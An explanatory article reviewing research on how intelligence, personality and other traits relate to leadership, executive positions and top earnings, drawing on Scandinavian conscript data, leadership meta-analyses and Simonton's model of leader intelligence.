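# What besides intelligence decides who gains political and economic power

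## What counts as power, and what “non-cognitive” means

In every large society a small number of people hold most of the political and economic power. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tried for more than a century to work out what sets these people apart. Intelligence is usually the first candidate, and it explains part of the difference, since those who govern states or own large fortunes tend to be cleverer than the average citizen. Yet few of them would come top in an intelligence test, and most top scorers never govern or own very much.

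The gap is visible in Sweden, where the army examined almost every man at about the age of 18 between 1970 and 1996. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer linked the results for 1.3 million men to the company register, where some 26,000 of them later appeared as chief executives. The median head of a large company (one with assets above roughly $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the men on the cognitive test. Fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5%, so what needs explaining is why most of them were able but not among the ablest. The sample leaves out women, and the results for chief executives may not apply to presidents or billionaires.

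### Power, wealth and status

Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, define power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. Control is asymmetric when one side depends more on the other than vice versa. The other side has to value the resource, so a manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want one. The resources can be punishments as well as rewards. Substitutes weaken power, so a manufacturer can dictate terms to competing suppliers, but the dependence reverses if one of them gains a monopoly.

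Under this definition, political power is control over what a state can give or inflict, such as laws, taxes, appointments, prosecutions and armed force. Economic power is control over wealth, firms, credit and jobs. Each can be used to gain the other. In Magee and Galinsky's example, a government can grant or deny legitimacy to a financial company, while the company gains power over the government over time through lobbying and campaign contributions.

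Older definitions of power, including those of Max Weber, Bertrand Russell and the political scientist Robert Dahl, required one party to influence another or overcome its resistance. Magee and Galinsky drop this requirement. If power is defined as influence, the claim that power produces influence is true by definition, and nobody can investigate when it fails. Their definition also fits ordinary cases better, since a press owner who has never telephoned a minister still has power over ministers who want good coverage.

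Status is the respect or admiration that other people grant. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) adds voluntary deference to the definition and separates status from both power and financial success. People control their own resources, but their status depends on what observers think of them, so an achievement that nobody notices adds nothing to it. A revered retired judge may have plenty of status and no power, while the despised heir to a mining fortune has plenty of power and no status. Status does tend to bring power, because people entrust budgets and offices to those they respect. Power brings status less reliably, because observers often judge the powerful harshly when they think the position undeserved.

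Gaining a position, keeping it and using it well are three different achievements. Psychologists call the first *leader emergence*, meaning that a group accepts or chooses someone as its leader, and the third *leader effectiveness*. An heir can gain a throne without any talent for winning followers, keep it for forty years and govern badly. Magee and Galinsky review evidence that power changes how its holders think and act in ways that help them keep it, and that people expect more of those who already have status and give them more chances. But Keltner (2008) and his co-authors propose that groups give power to people who seem to advance the group's interests, and then restrain them through reputation and gossip. Since the three achievements can call for different qualities, a study of who wins promotion is weak evidence about who governs well.

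### What intelligence tests measure

An intelligence test is a set of problems with right answers. The Swedish army's test had four parts, covering inductive reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Alfred Binet built the first IQ test because a minister in Paris wanted to identify pupils who needed special teaching. In an early American version, the Stanford-Binet, the score was the child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. That ratio makes no sense for adults, so David Wechsler replaced it with a comparison against other people of the same age. A modern IQ is therefore a position in a ranking, with 100 as the average, and a score of 120 does not mean someone is 20% more intelligent than average.

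People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Borghans, Duckworth and colleagues (2008) report in *The Economics and Psychology of Personality Traits* that a single general factor, called *g*, often accounts for half or more of the variation across quite different tests. They also cite a large body of work finding that *g* alone is not enough to explain the pattern. One common division below *g* is between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and developed skill. Abstract picture puzzles such as Raven's matrices lean towards fluid intelligence, while school achievement tests lean heavily towards crystallized intelligence.

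Test scores reflect motivation and anxiety as well as reasoning. Almlund, Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in *Personality Psychology and Economics*, say that personality and incentives heavily influence standard measures of cognition. Heckman and Kautz (2012) complain that many social scientists treat IQ tests, achievement tests and school grades as interchangeable. This is a problem for any study that uses exam results to attribute someone's rise to “intelligence”, because diligence also helps with exams.

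Intelligence is often defined more broadly than what tests measure. A task force of the American Psychological Association included the ability "to adapt effectively to the environment" in its definition. A politician who can sense the mood of a crowd surely has this ability, but the tests have no item for it. Some writers go further and equate intelligence with achieving one's goals, which would make anyone who succeeded in seizing power intelligent by definition. Here, *cognitive ability* and *measured intelligence* mean only what tests of reasoning, verbal, spatial and numerical skill measure.

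### Why economists say “non-cognitive”

Economists took up the word "non-cognitive" as a contrast to such tests. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray showed that adolescents' test scores predict many aspects of their adult success. Heckman (2008) replied that personality affects many of the same outcomes as strongly as cognitive ability does, and that the achievement tests used in the book reflect both. The economist Shelly Lundberg describes a similar, older finding that lower rates of quitting and absenteeism explain nearly all of the relationship between finishing high school and earning more.

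The Perry Preschool study was an experiment that enriched the early environment of disadvantaged American children with low IQs. By the age of ten, the children in the programme had the same average IQ as the control group. Researchers followed both groups into their forties, and the programme group did far better on a variety of measures of social and economic achievement. Something other than IQ had clearly changed, and Borghans and colleagues attribute the gap to personality and motivation. But the study followed poor children, and it doesn't show what decides who becomes prime minister. Borghans and colleagues also note that cognitive ability predicts performance across a wider variety of tasks than personality traits, each of which matters for particular tasks.

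“Non-cognitive” is a convenient label but a poor one, and some of the people who made it popular have given it up. Borghans and colleagues, who include Heckman, avoid it because “few aspects of human behavior are devoid of cognition”. D’Eon (2015), in *Non-cognitive does not work; we need a new name*, makes the same complaint about medical schools, which put complex communication and ethical reasoning under the heading when they select students. Political skills also require thinking, much of which IQ tests miss. Persuading a hostile committee requires inferring what each member wants and fears. Planning a campaign takes memory, foresight and attention, and psychologists class planning under “executive function”, a group of mental processes that, on many measures, is only loosely related to IQ. Borghans and colleagues mention patients with brain lesions who can still reason but have lost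 much of their ability to plan and to get on with others.

*Non-cognitive* is best read as “not measured by cognitive tests”. According to *List of resources on noncognitive skills* (2015), a guide on an economics blog, the word has survived because it is a convenient label for the differences between people that those tests miss. In the Swedish study, it referred to a psychologist's rating of a conscript's responsibility, initiative, persistence and emotional stability, based on an interview. Elsewhere it usually refers to the Big Five personality traits, which are extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Most personality measures correlate only weakly with IQ, and even openness, one of the exceptions, has a correlation of only about 0.3. In the study of power, the word also has to cover advantages that are not psychological traits, such as height, looks,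 a rich family, loyal allies and luck.

### Reading the numbers

A standard deviation (SD) is a unit of distance from the average. On the usual IQ scale, 1 SD is 15 points, so an IQ of 130 is 2 SD above the average. The Swedish army reported its scores in stanines, a nine-step scale on which every step except the first and last is half an SD wide. A percentile is the share of people who score lower. The median large-company chief executive was at the 83rd percentile of cognitive ability. On a bell-shaped curve, that is a little under 1 SD above the average, or an IQ of about 114.

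A correlation, written *r*, shows how closely two measures move together. It runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, with a minus sign if one measure falls as the other rises. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, makes *r* easier to interpret by dividing people into thirds on each measure and counting how often the thirds match. If two measures were unrelated, 33.3% of the people in the top third on one would be in the top third on the other.

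| Correlation | Typical example | Share of the top third on one measure who are also in the top third on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Conscientiousness and physical health | 35.3% |
| 0.15 | A parent's and a child's personality trait | 39.4% |
| 0.25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 43.6% |
| 0.50 | A person's own and a friend's rating of a trait | 54.9% |
| 0.70 | Two questionnaires on neuroticism | 65.6% |

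The last row of the table shows measurement error. Two questionnaires meant to capture the same trait in the same person correlate at only about 0.70, so each contains a good deal of noise, which lowers its correlation with everything else. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose one of these questionnaires correlates at 0.20 with promotion, and the promotion records contain no errors. Taking 0.70 as the questionnaire's reliability, the corrected figure is 0.20 divided by √0.70, or about 0.24. This estimates the correlation for the trait itself, while an employer using the actual questionnaire would get the uncorrected 0.20. Published figures may be of either kind, and comparing a corrected figure with an uncorrected one makes the uncorrected one look weaker than it should.

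A correlation, even a corrected one, doesn't establish a cause. Confidence may help people gain power, but gaining power may also make them confident. The Swedish tests partly avoid this problem because the army gave them before the men had much experience of leading anyone. Natural experiments, in which chance or a rule assigns people to conditions much as an experimenter would, can also help. In an election decided by a few dozen votes, for example, the winner and the loser are probably much alike, so if narrow winners are consistently richer than narrow losers ten years later, holding office is the likely reason.

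A correlation of 0.3 means that someone 1 SD above average on the trait can expect to be 0.3 SD above average on the outcome. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, which is only 9% here and makes the relationship look trivial. Bruce Alberts, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote to *Newsweek* that cognitive tests predicted only “about nine percent of the variation in job performance” (Lubinski, 1996). But variance is the SD squared, so explained variance is in squared units, which Del Giudice (2021) points out have a very non-linear relation to real effects.

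Such a modest slope has large effects at the extremes, where power lies. Suppose both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.3, and only the top 1% on the outcome count as successful. Someone 1 SD above average on the trait then has about a 1.7% chance of success, between five and six times the chance of someone 1 SD below average (about 0.3%).

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, therefore consider even a correlation of 0.05 potentially important once its effects accumulate. They call 0.30 a large effect and suspect that most psychological findings of 0.40 or more are gross overestimates. But Mõttus's warning still holds, because more than 98% of the people 1 SD above average in the example fail. A correlation of this size therefore poorly predicts what will happen to any one of them.

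### How able the powerful are, and how much ability helps

How able powerful people are is a different question from how much ability raises a person's chance of becoming powerful. Because powerful positions are so few, one can be high while the other is low.

Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, the psychologist's rating and height into a single score, weighting each by how much it seemed to matter in the selection of chief executives. The median head of a large company scored higher than 95% of Swedish men, but a score that high did not make a man likely to run a large company. More than 60,000 men scored higher than that median executive. Some 18,000 of them were pursuing careers in management, over a hundred for every large-company chief, so lack of interest can't fully explain why so few ran large companies. About 3,600 ran smaller firms.

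Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear “necessary but not sufficient”. “Necessary” is a little strong for cognitive ability alone, because 31% of the large-company chief executives scored in the same range as the lower three-quarters of the male population.

Of these executives, 17% came from the top 4% in cognitive ability. Dividing the group's share of the posts by its share of the population shows that very high scorers were about four times as common among the executives as among Swedish men in general. People who hear only that fewer than a fifth of the executives came from the top 5% often conclude that intelligence hardly matters in business, which is as common a mistake as the opposite one.

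## How well intelligence and personality predict who becomes a leader

The Swedish records cover one demanding job. Most research on who becomes a leader is about people in more ordinary roles, namely students working in groups, military officers, supervisors and middle managers. A typical study measures a trait in a few dozen or a few hundred people and records which of them lead or how well they lead. Studies of this size often get different results, so psychologists pool them in a *meta-analysis*, which averages the correlations and gives larger samples more weight.

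### Intelligence

The standard estimate comes from *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004), which combined 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for measurement error. If one person in ten becomes a leader of some kind, this correlation implies about a 14% chance for someone 1 SD above average in intelligence and about a 6% chance for someone 1 SD below average.

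The other figure, 0.27, also corrects for *range restriction*, which occurs when everyone in a sample has passed some filter. A company that hires only graduates employs few people with low scores, so its managers differ less in intelligence than the public does, and intelligence can explain less of the difference between them. By the usual formula, a correction from 0.21 to 0.27 implies that scores in the samples varied only about three-quarters as much as scores in the population. The higher figure is the better guide to who rises from the general public, while the lower one is closer to what a company can expect when it promotes from its own staff.

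Even 0.27 is much lower than psychologists used to believe. In 1986 Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger reported a corrected correlation of about 0.5 between intelligence and being seen as a leader. They drew on studies that Mann (1959) had collected, which counted many different things as intelligence. Of the 69 measures in Mann's review, 24 were adjective ratings, which record somebody's impression of a person. The most frequently used measures included school or college grades and the number of responses a person gave to the Rorschach inkblots.

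The adjective ratings matter because Judge, Colbert and Ilies found that perceived intelligence correlates more strongly with leadership than intelligence measured by a written test does. Observers may be picking up abilities that the tests miss, or they may see someone leading and conclude that the person must be clever. Judge, Colbert and Ilies read their results as support for *implicit leadership theory*, which holds that people carry a mental picture of a typical leader, intelligence included, and accept those who match it. If they are right, looking clever helps people win followers whatever their test scores. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites a correlation of 0.17, from Judge, Colbert and Ilies's meta-analysis, between tested intelligence and how effective others think a leader is.

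Intelligence was more closely related to leadership when leaders were under little stress, and when they were directive, meaning that they told the group what to do. Both results fit the psychologist Fred Fiedler's *cognitive resource theory*. The theory holds that clever leaders help a group by making better plans, and that a plan helps only if the leader turns it into instructions. Stress, from a hostile boss for instance, uses up attention that would have gone into planning, so leaders under stress fall back on experience. Contests for high office are stressful, so tested intelligence may help less there than the average correlation implies, though this extrapolates from much calmer settings.

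### Personality

Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002), in *Personality and leadership*, did the same for the Big Five, using 222 correlations from 73 samples. The table gives their overall figures, which combine studies of leader emergence and leader effectiveness, next to their figures for effectiveness alone.

| Trait | Correlation with leadership overall | Correlation with leader effectiveness only |
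|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Openness | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.08 | 0.21 |

For every trait except agreeableness, more than 90% of the individual correlations had the same sign, so the pattern doesn't depend on a few odd studies. The best weighted combination of the five traits has a correlation of 0.48 with leadership (the multiple correlation), which corresponds to about 23% of the variance. Because that figure combines five traits, it is fairer to compare intelligence, at 0.21, with the strongest single trait, extraversion, at 0.31. In the example where one person in ten leads, someone 1 SD above average in extraversion has about a 15% chance of leading, compared with about 5% for someone 1 SD below. That gap is somewhat larger than the one for intelligence.

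A fairer comparison puts all the traits into one model, because they overlap. Open people, for instance, tend to score higher on intelligence tests. *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011) did this with data from 13 earlier meta-analyses and 46 individual studies. Gender, intelligence and the Big Five together explained 22% of the variance in leader effectiveness. When this explained variance was divided among the predictors, extraversion accounted for 35% of it, conscientiousness for 27%, emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) for 14%, openness for 13% and intelligence for 8%, which is less than 2% of the total variance.

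The Big Five correlations that DeRue and colleagues used match the overall column in the table above to two decimal places. They updated the 2002 estimates with newer studies, but they seem to have started from the figures that mix being chosen with leading well, so their ranking partly reflects what gets people chosen, not only how well they lead. If they had used the right-hand column, agreeableness would have had far more than the 1% share they gave it, and conscientiousness would have had less.

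### Being chosen and leading well

Psychologists often study leadership emergence by giving a group of strangers a task without appointing a leader, then asking members or observers who led. They study leadership effectiveness among people who already hold a leadership position, using ratings from bosses and subordinates or, less often, the group's results. An extravert who talks a lot may do very well in the first kind of study because the others have little else to judge by.

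The overall figures in the table are averages over studies of emergence and studies of effectiveness, so where the effectiveness figure is below the overall one, the emergence figure must be above it. Conscientiousness must therefore have a correlation of more than 0.28 with emergence, although its correlation with effectiveness is only 0.16. Agreeableness shows the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.21 with effectiveness and one that must be below 0.08 with emergence. Kind and cooperative people are hardly more likely than others to become leaders, but they seem to be better at it when they do. Antonakis and colleagues found a similar pattern among middle managers rated by their coworkers. Agreeableness was a surprisingly strong predictor, while conscientiousness had only weak effects.

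There is much less evidence about how well leaders' groups perform than about how leaders are rated. DeRue and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.04 between a leader's intelligence and the group's performance, based on six samples totalling 291 people, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.16. For conscientiousness they report 0.31, from five samples totalling 203 people. These samples are too small to settle whether more intelligent leaders get better results. By contrast, Judge, Colbert and Ilies found in a larger collection of studies that intelligence correlated equally well with objective and perceived measures of leadership.

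*Great man or great myth*, a quantitative review of individual differences and effective leadership, found that the correlations between traits and leadership vary with the leader's level in the organisation, the type of organisation, and how researchers measure both the trait and the leadership. A single average across sergeants, shift supervisors and executives hides these differences.

DeRue and colleagues also compared traits with behaviours such as setting clear goals, showing concern for staff or offering a vision of the future. Behaviour explained 47% of the variance in leader effectiveness, more than twice as much as traits did. They argue that behaviour affects effectiveness more directly and that traits work partly through behaviour, as when an extravert finds it easier to speak enthusiastically about a plan. Another possible explanation is that the same followers often rate both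 the behaviour and the effectiveness, and someone who likes the boss will probably rate both highly. Amari (2023), in *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, calls this common-method bias and says it can inflate correlations throughout leadership research.

Amari, whose thesis pools earlier meta-analyses with a total sample of 640,388, objects more broadly that psychologists call such correlations "effect sizes" without having shown any effect. A causal claim is more plausible for traits than for behaviour, because people have most of their personality before they lead. But other causes can still produce both the trait and the position. An expensive school may make a child more confident and also introduce him to future employers, and a study that leaves out schooling will attribute the whole advantage to confidence. The Swedish army tested men before they had led anyone, but many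 studies give personality questionnaires to people who already lead, so the answers may partly reflect the position.

Gignac and Szodorai, whom Amari cites, reviewed more than 700 meta-analytic correlations from research on individual differences and found that fewer than 3% reached 0.50. They suggest treating 0.10 as small, 0.20 as moderate and, like Funder and Ozer, 0.30 as large. By that standard, the correlation with leadership is moderate for intelligence and large for extraversion.

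### Simonton's four models

All of these correlations assume a straight line, in which every extra point of intelligence helps as much as the last. If intelligence helps up to some level and then starts to hurt, a straight line averages the rise and the fall and makes the relationship look weak. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed this pattern in his 1985 article *Intelligence and Personal Influence in Groups*, which contains four models, each adding an assumption to the one before. Antonakis, Simonton and colleagues explain the models in their paper testing the theory.

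In the first model, people accept a leader who is better than they are at solving problems. If intelligence in the group follows a bell curve, a potential leader's influence depends on the share of members who score lower. That share is 50% for someone at the group's average, 84% at 1 SD above average, and 98% at 2 SD. Each step adds less than the previous one, but influence keeps rising with intelligence.

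The second model also accounts for comprehension. A very clever person may propose solutions that others can't follow or use words they don't know. Simonton estimates that a leader can influence only people who score up to about 1 SD below him. Their share of the group is largest, at 38%, when the leader is half an SD above average.

This model assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, because, Simonton argues, simplified language may sound condescending to less able listeners and unsophisticated to more able ones. The model depends heavily on this assumption. If a leader can explain a complicated plan in words that satisfy everyone, comprehension stops mattering and the first model applies again. Some politicians clearly can do this, so being too clever should hurt them little or not at all.

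The third model adds rivals. Members who are cleverer than the leader can find fault with his proposals, so Simonton subtracts their share of the group from the share who understand. Let z be the number of SDs by which the leader is above the group's average, and let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve below that point. The share who understand is Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1), and the share able to criticise is 1 − Φ(z). The difference between them is

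2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1.

The maximum is where the slope of this expression is zero. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, written φ, so the condition is 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1). Since φ(z) is proportional to e^(−z²/2), the ratio φ(z − 1)/φ(z) equals e^(z − 1/2). Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19. On the usual IQ scale, this is 18 points above the group's average.

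| Leader's position above the group average | IQ, if the group averages 100 | Share who can follow the leader | Share cleverer than the leader | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 0.5 SD | 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 1 SD | 115 | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 1.19 SD | 118 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 2 SD | 130 | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 3 SD | 145 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a leader with an IQ of 115 does almost as well as one at 118, and the exact figure of 1.19 SD shouldn't be taken too seriously. The comprehension limit of 1 SD is a guess, but doubling it moves the peak only to about 1.35 SD. The weight given to critics makes more difference. If each critic cancels out *w* followers, the peak is at 0.5 + ln(1 + *w*) SD, which is 0.5 SD when *w* is 0 and 1.6 SD when *w* is 2. Simonton expects critics to count for more in groups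 that care mainly about getting a task done, and for less in groups that look to a leader for emotional support.

The fourth model allows for differences in average intelligence between groups, and Simonton's examples range from juvenile gangs to national parliaments. The model puts the best score for a leader at about 1.2 SD above any group's average, so someone can be too clever to lead one group and not clever enough to lead another.

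### The test on middle managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the fourth model on middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies in industries such as insurance, food and banking. The full sample was 379 managers in 30 countries, but only 171 took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general intelligence. Their average score was equivalent to an IQ of about 111.

About 2,900 subordinates, peers and superiors rated the managers anonymously. The companies' personnel offices supplied the raters' names, so managers could not choose their raters. The raters answered questions about leadership styles that people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring others with a vision, working out a strategy and helping staff reach their goals. The analysis controlled for the Big Five personality traits, age, gender, company, country and year.

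Simonton's theory predicts that ratings peak when a manager's IQ is 18 points above the average of the people they manage. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that this average was about 106, which is typical of office workers, so ratings should have peaked at a manager's IQ of 124. The actual peak was at about 120, and the difference was within sampling error. Ratings on eight of the ten leadership styles followed the expected curve, though one of the eight results was only marginally significant. On average, a linear effect of intelligence explained only half a percentage point of variance in ratings beyond what the other traits explained, and allowing a curve explained another 3.4 points. A linear analysis alone would therefore have made intelligence look almost irrelevant to the ratings.

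A second prediction was that managers who were too clever or not clever enough would be rated higher on the styles people associate with bad leaders, such as avoiding decisions or stepping in only after something has gone wrong. Antonakis and colleagues found no significant effect of intelligence on these ratings.

The evidence for the downward half of the curve is weak. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that only about 38 of the 171 managers had an IQ above 120, and about ten were above 128. A curve with a squared term also has to turn down somewhere, so it can show a decline even when the true relationship rises and then levels off, as in Simonton's first model. At an IQ of 124, the slopes for the eight styles taken together were not distinguishable from zero. Estimated ratings above that level depend mostly on a handful of people and on the shape the researchers chose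 for the curve.

The model could also have fit noise, because it had 38 predictors plus the squared term for 171 people. Antonakis and colleagues checked for this by predicting each manager's ratings from the data on all the others. The average error was 0.33 with intelligence in the model and 0.37 without it, so intelligence did help somewhat to predict the ratings.

The observed peak at an IQ of 120 is close to the predicted 124, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because the prediction depends on numbers that nobody measured. Antonakis and colleagues mention that they may have overestimated the average IQ of the managers' groups by 4 points. They also suggest that these managers may have had to provide somewhat more emotional support than the theory's balanced case assumes, which would lower the peak. Office workers also probably vary less in intelligence than the whole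 population, and if their SD is 12 points instead of 15, the model predicts a peak of 120. Because such small changes in the assumptions can explain the gap, the theory needs tests in which researchers measure the followers' intelligence as well as the leader's.

The study measured how people saw their managers, so Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that very high intelligence makes leaders worse at the job. A brilliant manager might make better decisions and still get mediocre ratings. They quote an earlier psychologist's remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Simonton likewise found that the American presidents he judged the most brilliant won by the narrowest margins. The study also didn't test who becomes a leader in the first place, because everyone in it already had a management post.

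Antonakis and colleagues found a peak at an IQ of 120, but only in one kind of group's ratings of one kind of leader. They therefore reject the broader claim, made famous by Malcolm Gladwell in *Outliers* (2008), that IQ points above roughly 120 bring no measurable advantage in the real world. They expect a much higher peak among chief executives, whose work is more about solving problems and less about looking after a team, and they think there may be no peak at all at the very top.

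They call their study the first direct test of Simonton's theory and ask for larger and more varied samples. Politics would be a good place to test it further, because a politician usually has to win over two groups in succession. Suppose the members of a parliament have an average IQ of 115 and the voters an average of 100, with the usual spread in both. By Simonton's fourth model, the ideal leader would have an IQ of about 133 for the parliament and about 118 for the voters. A party whose members of parliament choose its leader would then tend to pick someone more intelligent than the voters want.

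## How intelligent top earners, chief executives and politicians are

Simonton's theory is about whom followers would prefer. It doesn't show how intelligent the people at the top are, which is hard to study because presidents and billionaires rarely publish their test scores. The best direct evidence comes from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where for decades the armed forces tested the intelligence of most young men. Government registers show what those men earned, and often what jobs they held, some twenty years later.

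The Swedish army tested about 94% of the men in each year's intake before their service began. The Finnish army tests conscripts in the first weeks of service, so it misses men who chose civilian service or had a medical exemption. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a short paper that its author labels very preliminary, has scores for 80% of native-born Finnish men born between 1962 and 1979. Coverage is about 85% for all but the lowest earners and falls to 69% in the bottom tenth, so the missing scores matter more for studying the poor than the rich.

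### The Swedish plateau

Most researchers measure how earnings rise with ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, instead sorted 59,387 Swedish men by their average wage over eleven years around the age of 40, then calculated the average cognitive test score at each wage level. They expected scores to level off near the top, because they thought family connections and early luck would matter more there than ability.

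Across most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, the average score levelled off at roughly 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2%, according to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works. Scores showed a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. Keuschnigg and his co-authors concluded that, on this one dimension of merit, they saw no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are "more deserving" than people who earn half as much (quoted in Oikofuge, *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*).

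Intelligence scores level off among the highest earners, but at a high level. Someone 1 SD above average has outscored 84% of men. Popular accounts understated this. CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?*, a summary from the European Union's research information service, claims that the biggest earners "aren't that much smarter than the average person".

### Finland and Norway

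Terviö repeated the analysis on Finnish men and found no plateau. His curve looks much like the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, but then it gets steeper. Men in the top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of the test, 12 points above men at the 90th percentile of earnings. The difference between men at the 90th and 80th percentiles of earnings was only 8 points. Of the Finnish top 1%, 29% had the highest stanine, whereas in the Swedish data that share drops steeply above the 97th percentile of pay.

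Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to compare more than 350,000 men in Finland with as many in Norway. In both countries the top 1% of earners scored on average 1 SD above median earners, who scored about half an SD above the bottom 1%. Scores rose fastest with earnings among top earners, almost none of whom had very low scores. The paper appeared online in 2024 in the same journal as the Swedish one. The blog Marginal Revolution reprints its abstract in *IQ matters more at the very top*, and Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) have released a replication package.

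The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Median earners have roughly average scores, so the top 1% of earners in Finland and Norway, as in Sweden, score only about 1 SD above the average man. The dispute is about the men just below the top 1%, who score as high as the top 1% or slightly higher in Sweden but clearly lower in Finland.

An ordinary, constant correlation would also produce a curve that steepens at the top. On a bell curve, the 50th and 60th percentiles are only 0.25 SD apart, while the 90th and 99th are more than 1 SD apart. If ability rises by a fixed amount for each SD of earnings rank, a graph drawn by percentile must get steeper near the top. So only the Swedish plateau needs a special explanation.

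### What might explain the difference

The stanine scale doesn't seem to cause this pattern, even though its highest step covers the top 4% and so gives exceptionally able men the same score as others in that group. Terviö drew his curve with both stanines and nearly continuous scores, and the shape hardly changed. A ceiling also can't explain why top stanines become rarer among the best-paid Swedes, because it would hide differences among the men who score 9 without reducing their number.

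Terviö found a steep curve near the top even though his wage data are top-coded, meaning that very high incomes are replaced with a single lower figure. Statistics Finland replaces wages in the top 1% with the median of that group, which affects almost 90% of the yearly wages of his highest earners. This should flatten the curve near the top, if it has any effect.

Persistent Ruminator's blog post *IQ & Income* offers age as the explanation for the conflict between the main Swedish result and Terviö's. In the Swedish figures for 2, 10 and 20 years into men's careers, the plateau seems to fade by year 20, so the blogger suggests that high intelligence pays off late. But the main Swedish result covers ages 35 to 45, the same as Terviö's, so age can't explain the conflict. Terviö also tried ages 35 to 40 and got nearly the same curve.

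The samples differ much more. Wash Park Prophet (2023), another blog, reproduces the Swedish paper's description of its data. Keuschnigg and his co-authors started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and kept the roughly 9% who had a score from the army's compulsory test and eleven years of work around the age of 40. The top 1% still contains about 590 men, so chance would typically move their average by less than a tenth of a stanine. The way the men were selected could be a problem, though. The sample includes men whom the army tested between 1971 and 1977. They were already over 30 by 1991, so under the stated rules they count only if they began full-time work unusually late. Terviö chose his men by year of birth. The shape barely changed when he required complete earnings records, but that doesn't test the effect of choosing men by when they started work.

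Income from ownership is another possible explanation. The Swedish study counted only wages, while Terviö counted wages and business income. Business owners can often take their profits as dividends or rising share values, so wages would be a poor measure of economic success near the top. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found in Swedish tax records that test scores predict capital income almost three times as strongly as they predict labour earnings. The ratio stayed above two when they compared brothers. They found a similar gap for women using school grades instead of the army test. A study of wages alone may therefore understate how able the richest people are, though Bastani and colleagues' estimate is an average over all men with capital income and doesn't isolate the top 1%. In Finland, leaving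 out business income made little difference to the curve.

Terviö also speculates that some future top earners in Sweden may not have tried hard on the test. He calls the difference a mystery and says he can't think of an economic mechanism that would make two such similar countries differ. For now the Finnish and Norwegian result is better supported, because it comes from far larger samples and holds in two countries.

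### Chief executives and other professions

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's study of Swedish chief executives uses the same army tests with much wider coverage. It also includes other well-paid professions, and pay follows ability only loosely across them. The SD column below is calculated from the study's averages.

| Group | Number of men | Average cognitive score (1 to 9) | SD above the average man | Psychologist's rating (1 to 9) | Average yearly labour income (thousand kronor) |
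|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 1,268,176 | 5.15 | 0 | 5.09 | 400 |
| Physicians | 9,384 | 7.49 | 1.2 | 6.37 | 834 |
| Heads of large companies | 148 | 7.16 | 1.0 | 7.36 | 6,219 |
| Engineers | 39,567 | 7.11 | 1.0 | 5.89 | 572 |
| Lawyers | 6,192 | 6.66 | 0.8 | 6.13 | 761 |
| Finance professionals | 8,823 | 6.32 | 0.6 | 6.21 | 1,071 |
| Heads of small companies | 21,937 | 6.02 | 0.5 | 6.14 | 752 |

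Physicians scored higher on the test than the heads of large companies, who earned more than seven times as much. Engineers scored the same as those executives but earned less than a tenth as much. Finance professionals were the best paid after the top executives and had the lowest scores of the four professions. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found no sign in Swedish records that talent in finance had improved, on average or at the top, while pay there rose sharply.

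These differences could help produce a plateau. If engineers and doctors are common just above €60,000, and financiers and owners of small companies are common further up, average ability can stop rising even if cleverer people earn more within each profession. Cleverer chief executives do tend to earn more. Adams and colleagues divided the 26,000 executives into 250 groups by company size and found that average ability rose steadily with average pay across the groups. But Finland has doctors and financiers too, so the mixture of professions would explain the conflict only if it differed between the countries.

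The executives stand out most on the psychologist's rating. The median head of a large company was at the 92nd percentile on that rating and the 83rd on cognitive ability. He was in the top 5% on a combined score that gives 58% of the weight to the rating, 31% to cognitive ability and 12% to height.

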